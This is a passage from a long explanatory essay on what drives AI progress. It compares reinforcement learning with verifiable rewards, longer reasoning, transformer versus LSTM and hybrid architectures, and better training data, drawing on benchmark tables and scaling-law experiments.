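| CNMO 2024, Chinese contest mathematics | 43.2% | 88.1% |
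| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 36.2% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 42.0% | 43.2% |
| IFEval, following instructions about format | 86.1% | 46.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, preference of a judge model | 70.0% | 24.7% |

The change of signal produced large gains, and the run was fairly cheap. It took 512 Nvidia chips about 198 hours, which Guo and colleagues price at $202,000. But the gains are concentrated in the kinds of problem that DeepSeek trained on. R1-Zero barely improved on V3 in software engineering, where the company had done little reinforcement learning. It was much worse than V3 at following instructions, and the judge model usually rated its answers poorly, even though it solved about twice as many contest problems.

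### What the base model could already do

Critics argue that RLVR mostly brings out abilities that a model acquired in pretraining, which researchers call elicitation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also describes post-training this way. One of DeepSeek's results supports this view. The company took R1-Zero's correct solutions to thousands of problems, made them more readable and trained the original base model to imitate them. The resulting model scored 59.0% on the 2024 AIME, before any reinforcement learning of its own. The base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so this small set of examples probably taught it little new mathematics and mainly taught it to use abilities it already had. However, R1-Zero first had to discover those solutions by learning from the verifier.

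Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the objection with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RLVR teaches new abilities, the trained model should still lead its base model when both have many attempts, but if it only makes good answers more frequent, the lead should disappear.

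The lead did disappear in these experiments. In one, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model's accuracy on a single attempt nearly tripled, but the share of problems it could solve at all fell by about five percentage points. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave much the same result as GRPO. The pattern was similar in models of up to 32 billion parameters, and in programming and visual problems as well as mathematics. Given many attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19. The base model solved the same 19 and four more.

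Some of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues therefore read its successful attempts at the hardest problems and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could classify. Guessing is nearly impossible in programming, where the code has to pass a set of tests. In one group of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23. Only one of the 20 was a problem the starting model had not solved.

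The measure can detect new abilities. DeepSeek had trained another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate R1's solutions, and this model stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts Yue and colleagues allowed. Imitating a stronger model had apparently taught it methods that it would rarely or never have found by itself.

Pass@256 is a generous test of ability, though. Someone who needs one answer can't use a correct solution among 256 attempts without a way to recognise it, so training that makes the model more likely to produce it on the first attempt is a real gain. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would solve every problem given an astronomical number of attempts, but their argument relies on the base model having succeeded within a practical number.

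### Random rewards

If a verifier mostly strengthens habits that a model already has, a much worse signal might sometimes have the same effect. Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. But Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

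*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found a gain for Qwen but not for Llama. It attributed the gain to contamination, meaning that Qwen had seen the test problems in training. When given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Almost any further training might help a model that has seen the problems recall their answers. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

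Shao and colleagues proposed a different explanation, based on the clipping in GRPO. Random rewards favour no answer on average, but clipping doesn't affect all words equally. If ε is 0.2, a word with a probability of 1% reaches its upper limit at 1.2%. A word with a probability of 90% can never reach its upper limit, which would be above 100%, although clipping still limits how far its probability can fall. Training therefore tends to strengthen what the model already does, which helps this Qwen model because it already has a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.

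Other researchers have disputed both explanations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the problems it used for training didn't overlap with Qwen's, and that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. Under a third theory, stronger models suffer less from wrong rewards because more of the answers rewarded by chance are correct. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that this can't be the whole explanation. It trained two saved versions of one OLMo 2 model, separated by only 5 billion tokens of training, on identical answers with identical random rewards. Both versions therefore had the same number of wrongly rewarded answers, but they responded differently across 16 pairs of runs.

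These results mean that a higher score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a model learned anything from a verifier. A convincing experiment needs test problems newer than the model and a comparison with random rewards. The evidence for elicitation has the same weakness, because Yue and colleagues relied mainly on Qwen2.5 models and on several older benchmarks. If those models had seen some of the problems, their base versions would solve more of them in 256 attempts, and RLVR would seem to add less than it did.

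Contamination is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek's results. On a 2025 AIME paper released after R1's training, R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15, while V3 averaged 3.3. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before the first reasoning model came out, so its original training data couldn't have included a reasoning model's output. After about 10,000 training steps, it scored 18.1% on the 2025 paper, compared with 4.6% for the version Alibaba trained to follow instructions.

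### Longer training and new skills

The longest run in the table from Yue and colleagues lasted 450 steps, which may be too short to show what RLVR can teach. R1-Zero hardly ever used the word "wait", which is a sign of a model reconsidering its work, in its first 4,000 steps, and used it often only after step 8,000. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer than usual and found tasks that it could solve but its base model could not, however many attempts the base model was given.

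More steps alone may not be enough, since Yue and colleagues' model solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each as training went on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why standard RLVR stalls. A model could learn the most from problems just beyond its ability, but it fails every attempt at them. The paper proposes a curriculum that orders the training so that progress on some problems makes harder ones solvable.

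Training that makes a model more reliable at steps it can already do could give it new abilities. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a billion attempts, which is too rare to observe in practice. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the long problem about 4% of the time. The model could already do every step, but in practice it couldn't solve the whole problem before the training. Whether this counts as elicitation or as learning something new depends partly on how those terms are defined.

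Experiments provide some support for this account. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), several found that RLVR can teach models to combine skills from pretraining, though it remains unclear how far models can learn entirely new ones.

There is also evidence that RLVR improves reasoning, even though it usually rewards only the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2026) argues that it indirectly encourages correct reasoning. For example, suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time. Then 90% of the rewarded attempts use sound reasoning, and training on them makes it more common.

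The elicitation objection therefore seems right about many short training runs on small models, but it doesn't establish a general limit on what models can learn from verifiers.

### Better training and longer answers

Reasoning models write far more before they answer than earlier models did, so some of their advantage comes from extra computation on each question. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to about a 10× increase in compute. They attributed roughly half of the gain to reinforcement learning and half to longer reasoning. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the half due to training is equivalent to about a 3× increase.

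Ho and Berg separated the two effects by testing a reasoning model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking turned off. Even then, it wrote about twice as much as its base model. The philosopher Toby Ord used the same data to correct for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He plotted the model's score against the number of tokens it wrote and measured how far its predecessor fell below that line. This gap is the gain from training when answers are the same length, and Ord attributed the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

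| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5, competition problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, contest mathematics | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord had to assume that the new model started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic had also improved the base model, the gain from reinforcement learning would be even smaller. But these results cover only one model from one company.

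The progress shown in the last column of the table also depended on the training signal. Ord points out that reinforcement learning also taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. Models without this training benefit much less from extra computation. On 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711. When Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each problem 16 times and took the most common answer, it used more tokens than R1 but barely improved. Without the new signal, most of the gain from longer answers would probably not have been available.

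In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much compute per answer. Laboratories could afford such increases in training at first because they had started with very little. Ord expects this to become impractical soon, so that most further gains from this kind of training will need longer answers. A laboratory pays for training once, but somebody has to pay for longer answers every time the model is used.

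*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagrees. It points out that a model may write more only because the task is larger, just as a person would take longer over it. It proposes comparing the model's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. On that measure, it tentatively attributes most progress in 2025 to models doing better at the same small fraction of the human price.

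### How much a verifier can teach

Ord has also estimated how little information a model gets from a verifier. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), he calculates that a model can learn at most 16 bits from each token of text early in pretraining, and about 3 bits once it can predict text well. A verifier that only passes or fails an answer provides at most one bit, however long the answer is, and provides the full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, the average is about 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected failure.

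One bit spread over an answer of 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than late in pretraining. Over a task that takes a million tokens, it is about three million times less. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with verifiers, the model wrote 512 answers in each of more than 10,000 steps. With a limit of one bit each, the roughly five million results contained at most about five million bits, or less than a megabyte. The text used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3-Base contained around 44 trillion bits by Ord's late-pretraining figure.

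The Qwen model could not have learned many new facts about mathematics from so little information. It could still have learned which of its existing methods work, which fits the elicitation account. But the number of bits is a poor measure of information's value, as Ord acknowledges. Knowing whether a proof succeeded is more valuable to a mathematician than knowing the exact wording of a forum comment. A more detailed reward could also provide more than one bit.

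A model can also learn a lot from few bits if it does enough computation of its own. The result of a game of Go provides only about one bit, but AlphaGo Zero used search to learn from these results and became superhuman. DeepSeek tried a similar search for language models but couldn't make it work at scale, partly because a text can continue in far more ways than a game of Go. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning produces great skill on narrow tasks and pretraining produces breadth. R1-Zero's uneven results are consistent with this.

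### Why the same signal failed on weaker models

Before building R1-Zero, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. Their answers became repetitive as they grew longer, and the extra reasoning didn't improve the results. DeepSeek then saw substantial gains with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

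One reason may be that, under GRPO, a weak model gets far less information than a strong one from the same verifier. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, a group of 16 has an 81% chance of containing at least one right answer. At 1%, the chance falls to 15%, and at 0.1% it is under 2%. A weak model therefore spends most of its training on groups with no right answers, which teach it nothing.

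A base model's training data matters as well as its size. Qwen2-Math-7B was no bigger than the smallest model that had failed, but Alibaba had specialised it in mathematics, and after DeepSeek's training it reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek-V3-Base had a similar advantage, because its corpus contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. The corpus also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it didn't add deliberately. Some of what R1-Zero appears to have discovered may therefore have begun as imitation of this text.

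The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 31 points below R1-Zero. A model that DeepSeek trained from the same base to imitate R1's solutions scored 72.6%. The smaller network was therefore capable of much better reasoning than reinforcement learning had produced, but it needed either a better starting point or a stronger model to learn from.

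Most of R1-Zero's lead over V3 in mathematics can be attributed to the verifier, since both models came from the same base. R1-Zero's score of 77.9% also depended on the corpus, architecture and compute used to produce that base model, which could already solve some of the problems.

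## Experiments that change the architecture and keep the data

DeepSeek built R1-Zero by changing the training signal and keeping the network. Other researchers have done the reverse, training different networks on the same text with the same next-word signal, which directly tests whether architectures are interchangeable. Most modifications to the transformer make little difference, but replacing it with an LSTM makes a large one, which probably grows with compute.

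### Modifications to the transformer

Researchers have proposed many improvements to the transformer since 2017, usually with some evidence that they help. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of them in the same software. They compared each with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters, keeping the corpus and either the number of parameters or the compute about the same. Most of the modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were minor changes, such as a new activation function, or made the model larger or slower, or had originally been developed in the software the team used. Some published gains may therefore depend on details of the code.

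Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), testing 19 newer modifications in models with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unmodified model three times to see how much its score varied by chance, and it averaged 48.3% on 12 language tests. After allowing for the number of comparisons, they found only two modifications that clearly beat it, by 0.9 and 0.7 points. Training with the second became unstable in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. Five modifications were clearly worse than the original, one of them by 16 points. The team used the same training settings for every model, so some of the weaker modifications might do better with settings chosen for them.

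Gundlach and colleagues measured changes like these as compute-equivalent gains. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising values before each layer's main operation instead of after it | 1.87× |
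| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| A simpler form of normalisation | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05× |

These gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer that combined the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, it would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Reverting one part of a modern design can therefore exaggerate how much that part contributed to progress. At this small scale, all the changes they tested, including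 the move from the LSTM to the transformer, add up to less than a tenfold gain.

### Two loss curves with different slopes

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text. The LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later words. An LSTM has to compress all the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, while attention can use any earlier word directly.

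Gundlach and colleagues then asked how the gap changes with compute. They trained modern transformers, retro transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on the web corpus C4. From each model's loss they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that even a perfect predictor would have on this text. What remains, the reducible loss, fell with compute C according to

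L − 1.9 = A × C^−α,

where A and α are constants for each kind of model. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, each of these curves is a straight line with slope −α. If two lines are parallel, the horizontal distance between them is constant, so the better design saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The two transformers' lines are nearly parallel. The LSTM's line is less steep, so the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows.

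Based on the exponents, ten times the compute cuts the modern transformer's reducible loss by 19% but the LSTM's by only 14%. The LSTM needs about 24 times the compute for the same 19% cut, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's budget widens the compute gap by a factor of about 2.4. This is why the gap grew from 7.9× at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29× at 2.5.

### Extending the curves to 2023

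The models in these experiments were tiny, so Gundlach and colleagues extended the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly the compute used to train a notable model in 2023. They also included the Chinchilla rebalancing and mixture-of-experts models, two changes they had not tested by training models.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
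| Kaplan-to-Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, mostly mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Combined | About 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are based on the logarithms of the gains, because the gains multiply. Measured this way, the two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88% of the total.

The rebalancing concerns how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan's team had advised spending most of any extra compute on more parameters. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that parameters and text should grow about equally. They described loss by the formula

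L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With 1.3 × 10^22 operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters and only 43 billion tokens to learn from. The Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 2.22 for the first and 2.12 for the second, and a model that follows the Chinchilla rule could reach 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute.

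Laboratories could get this gain by training smaller models on more text of the same kind, without a new architecture or a new kind of signal. The figure assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and the Chinchilla rule afterwards, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It can therefore have far more parameters without using more compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues used a 2× efficiency gain from earlier research because these models are hard to test at small scale, but that figure may be too low. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) draws on more than 300 trained models, and its 17.5-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model was more than seven times as efficient as an equivalent model that used all its parameters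 for every token. This comparison excludes the overhead from memory and communication between chips, which can be large.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the gain from mixture of experts also grows with scale. It cites the sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and another study's estimate of 20× at 10^20. The estimates differ in size, but both studies found that the gain rises with compute. If the gain were sevenfold instead of twofold, the total would be nearly 12,000×, which is closer to the estimate of 22,000× that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain.

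### Progress relative to what?

When a gain grows with scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the model used for comparison. Suppose a laboratory trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, which is about how fast the budgets of notable models have grown. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, even though the laboratory has invented nothing new since the first year. If mixture of experts is worth a constant 2×, the model's advantage over an ordinary transformer would not grow.

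Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, with compute held at 10^16 operations, all algorithmic progress since the LSTM amounts to perhaps 20×. That is less than the 32× hardware improvement they expect from ten years of Moore's law.

The transformer's advantage depends on scale, which makes it hard to separate the effect of architecture on progress from the effect of compute. Larger compute budgets would have produced much less progress without the transformer, which would have been a modest improvement at smaller budgets. Scale dependence can't explain gains made with little extra compute, though. Better data is a more likely explanation for those, according to the Epoch AI newsletter.

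### How far to trust the extrapolation

The total of 3,360× is much less certain than the finding that the slopes differ. The largest LSTM in the experiments used around 10^17 operations. The fitted lines imply that an LSTM would need about 10^25 to match a well-balanced early transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22. This extrapolates the transformer's line by about five orders of magnitude and the LSTM's by about eight, and either trend could change over that range.

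Small errors in the slopes greatly change the total gain when the lines are extrapolated this far. If the true difference between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total would be 485× or 35,860×, even if the lines still matched the measured loss at 10^16 operations. The transformer and the rebalancing still account for most of the total in the sensitivity tests, however. Summaries of an earlier version of the paper, such as Forethought's, give a total of 21,400× at a budget of about 2 × 10^23.

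The evidence is better at compute levels closer to those used in the experiments. At 2017 levels, the extrapolated gain is about 77×. Gundlach and colleagues cite another team's estimate of 20–50× at around 10^19 operations, and a study of speech models that also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs. A gain of tens of times when the transformer appeared is therefore fairly plausible.

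The researchers accept that better LSTM settings, as yet unknown, could narrow the gap or change the slopes. They tuned the LSTM by searching for the best learning rate at 11 sizes, and they found that a second layer made it worse. Removing dropout, a safeguard against overfitting, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. But they found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas the field has spent years learning how to scale transformers.

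All the models read passages of only 128 tokens, which should help the LSTM, since it has trouble with later words. But its training carried corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, which makes connections between words further apart harder to learn. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

A more basic limit is that the experiment can't measure the effect of better data. Every model was trained and tested on C4, so the results exclude any gains from a better corpus, human preferences or verifiers. The transformer's 72% is a share of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues counted, so it doesn't show whether architecture contributed more than data to overall progress. They mention a rough estimate of up to 3× from better datasets but leave it out of the total because it is so uncertain.

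### Newer alternatives to the transformer

For several years, other alternatives to the transformer also scaled badly. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten architectures on C4, with sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The standard transformer improved most reliably with scale, though it didn't always score best at a given size. Going from the "base" to the "large" size improved its prediction score by 8.4%. The same step improved the score of the Performer, which uses an approximation of attention that needs less computation, by only 2.7%. The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automatic search, was competitive on language tests at small sizes but fell behind at larger ones.

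In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process a whole passage in parallel during training. They did 672 training runs on one web corpus, with models of up to 7 billion parameters and compute budgets of up to 8.5 × 10^22 operations. xLSTM had the lower loss at every budget. The range includes the 2023 budget to which Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate, so recurrence itself can't be what held the old LSTM back.

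Much of xLSTM's lead comes from needing less compute on long passages. The compute that attention needs grows with the square of a passage's length, while xLSTM's grows in proportion to it. With passages of 8,192 tokens, an xLSTM can therefore have more parameters than a transformer for the same compute. The comparison wasn't neutral, because the training recipe came from an earlier xLSTM model and the team included Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM.

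Hybrid models, which mix attention with recurrent layers, may be better still. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) started from Olmo 3, a transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, and replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with a modern recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. They first trained transformers, purely recurrent models and hybrids on identical data, at seven sizes, and fitted a formula of the same form as Chinchilla's to each architecture. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable. When they gave all three architectures the same exponents, the constant above D was lower for the hybrid (83.7) than for the transformer (94.9).

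That 12% lower constant reduces the data term about as much as 1.8 times the text would, because with an exponent of 0.22, even doubling the text cuts the term by only 14%. The team's own projections, from curves fitted without the shared exponents, range from 1.3 times fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion.

The results of a full-scale run are fairly consistent with this. With 7 billion parameters, the hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and matched its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. After the main stage of pretraining, the hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 in mathematics (27.0 to 23.3) but lower in programming (17.1 to 19.6), and it moved ahead in programming only after further training on selected data. The two models also differed in a few training settings, so the smaller runs are a cleaner comparison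 of the architectures.

Merrill and colleagues also suggest why the hybrid has an advantage. Attention is good at looking things up but poor at tracking something that keeps changing, and recurrent layers have the opposite strengths. One of their tests requires both, much like watching someone swap cups around and then saying what is under a particular cup. As the sequences got longer, the transformer and the purely recurrent model made more mistakes, while the hybrid remained almost perfect. The researchers also prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that neither a pure transformer nor a purely recurrent model can solve some problems of this kind. If that is right, no amount of text would make the three architectures equivalent, at least on those problems.

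Purely linear designs also still struggle to look things up in ordinary language models. *Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) trained models with 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Those that used only linear attention, in which computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, were worse than a transformer at retrieving information, but a hybrid nearly matched the transformer.

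Betker's claim that architectures converge if they train for long enough has some support. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) estimated the loss that each architecture would approach with unlimited text. For models of fixed size, the transformer's limit was almost the same as the hybrids', although it approached that limit more slowly. When model size and data grew together, the transformer's limit was the highest, and therefore the worst. Laboratories increase both, so the second comparison is closer to what they face.

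### The experiment behind the equivalence claim

The equivalence that Morris cites apparently comes from *Pretraining Without Attention*, in which a gated state-space model tied with a transformer on language tests. Both averaged 83.3 after training on 11 billion tokens and 84.8 after 29 billion. This is good evidence that attention wasn't essential for those tests in models of about 350 million parameters with passages of 128 tokens.

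The matching scores are poor evidence that the dataset sets a ceiling, since both models were still improving when their scores matched. The averages also hide differences between tasks. After 11 billion tokens, the state-space model was ahead by 4.6 points at judging whether sentences are grammatical and behind by 3.0 points at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The same experiment is also evidence against the weaker version of interchangeability, that models with equal loss on the same corpus have equal abilities. Wang and colleagues report that the state-space model without gating had a similar pretraining loss to the gated one, but its average score was about six points lower. The ungated model matched the transformer at deciding whether a film review was positive (91.6 to 91.5), but scored only 60.5 to the transformer's 76.8 at judging whether one sentence followed from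 another. Comparing two sentences probably matters for predicting only a small share of the words in ordinary text, so a model can be bad at it without much effect on its average loss.

Other architecture changes also produced a mismatch between loss and test scores. Tay and colleagues tested the Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the network. A large Funnel Transformer had a lower loss than a medium-sized standard transformer (1.69 versus 1.75) but scored worse on a set of difficult language tests (67.1 versus 74.0). In the Tencent experiments, replacing the function that makes attention weights add up to one raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points.

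Mayilvahanan and colleagues, by contrast, found that transformers and Mamba had almost the same relation between loss and test scores. Both were strong, already refined designs, whereas many of the mismatches involve designs that lack something attention normally provides. Equal loss is therefore a reasonable guide for comparing good architectures, but not for judging whether an unfamiliar one is good.

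Most variants of the transformer are interchangeable. The best recurrent and hybrid models are approximately interchangeable with them, with measured compute savings of around twofold or less. The LSTMs that researchers had in 2017 are not. If the transformer had never been invented, researchers using those LSTMs would have needed tens of times more compute to reach the same loss, and probably hundreds of times more by 2023.

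Morris also allows that researchers might have "found something else entirely", which is more plausible. Forethought points out that if a gain grows with compute, it becomes harder to miss. Even a badly built transformer would look far better than an LSTM at today's scale, so someone would probably have noticed it, or one of its modern rivals, once budgets were large enough. On that view, the transformer itself was replaceable, but progress still needed a similar architecture.

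## Experiments that vary the model and the data together

To find out whether architecture or data contributed more, researchers have to vary both. Experiments that train different architectures on the same text can't show this. OpenAI did a simple version of the comparison with GPT-1 in 2018, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han did a much fuller one in September 2026. In both, the data made more difference than the model, but only the GPT-1 experiment removed a whole kind of training signal.

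### GPT-1 with one part removed

Radford and colleagues pretrained GPT-1, a 12-layer transformer, on unpublished books, then trained it further on labelled examples of each language task. For comparison, they trained the same transformer on the labelled examples alone, and they trained an LSTM in both stages.

| Task | GPT-1 | Without pretraining | LSTM instead of transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 82.0 | 30.9 | 71.8 |
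| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 45.4 | 18.9 | 30.3 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 81.8 | 75.7 | 73.7 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 82.3 | 79.4 | 83.2 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 74.7 | 59.9 | 69.1 |

Removing pretraining lowered the average score by 14.8 points, and replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered it by 5.6. Much of the first drop came from the sentence-similarity task, where the score fell by 51 points. Without that task, the average losses are about 9.5 and 4.8 points, so pretraining still mattered about twice as much. But in judging whether one sentence follows from another, switching to an LSTM lowered the score more than removing pretraining did.

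Neither comparison is quite fair. The LSTM had a single layer of 2,048 units, and a larger or better-tuned one might have come closer to the transformer. Removing pretraining took away most of the training compute as well as the books, which GPT-1 was trained on 100 times. OpenAI didn't report results for an LSTM without pretraining, so we can't tell whether the transformer benefited more from the books than an LSTM would have.

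Even so, this experiment bears directly on the signal thesis, because without pretraining the model lost next-word prediction as a training signal and had only labels to learn from. Later experiments kept next-word prediction and changed the training text.

### Millidge's argument

In August 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of what analysts call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls his argument the best one for this view. Millidge's main example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. The two have almost the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's data, which were more plentiful and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks measure.

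Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares them to a child from the jungle and a child drilled for an exam since birth. The second child will do much better in the exam even if the two are equally bright. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't include them.

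Millidge also explains why analysts might overlook the effect. Companies don't usually release a large new model trained on an old corpus. A model of GPT-4's size trained on text like GPT-3's would probably be much worse than GPT-4, but without such a model for comparison, analysts can easily credit the whole improvement to size.

The comparison of Llama 2 with Qwen3 isn't controlled. Training on more text takes more compute, and Alibaba also trained Qwen3 with reinforcement learning. Millidge accepts that the switch to RLVR was a real algorithmic change, though one that depended heavily on data. But Millidge also counts reinforcement-learning environments and experts' written reasoning as data, along with the large sums that companies pay for them. "Data progress" in this sense includes both better text and new kinds of training signal, so the argument could be right and we still wouldn't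 know which of them mattered.

Millidge offered this as a judgement from experience and proposed testing it by training a 2022 model recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both a 2022 corpus and a 2025 corpus, with the same compute. Millidge would have bet heavily on the corpora making the larger difference.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

In one such experiment, Patel and Han chose a published model recipe and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. For 2019 they used GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, a corpus of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For 2025 they used the recipe of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and UltraFineWeb, a far larger corpus whose makers had trained a classifier to predict which web text would improve a model. The recipes differed in their optimizer settings, initial parameters, normalisation,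 activation functions and encoding of word positions, but all seven were for transformers.

The two researchers trained models at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 operations. At each budget they tried several model sizes and found the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. All the models used the same tokenizer and a context length of 2,048 tokens.

Loss was not useful for comparing the corpora, because simple, repetitive text is easy to predict and a model can have a low loss on it without being good at anything else. Patel and Han therefore used OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

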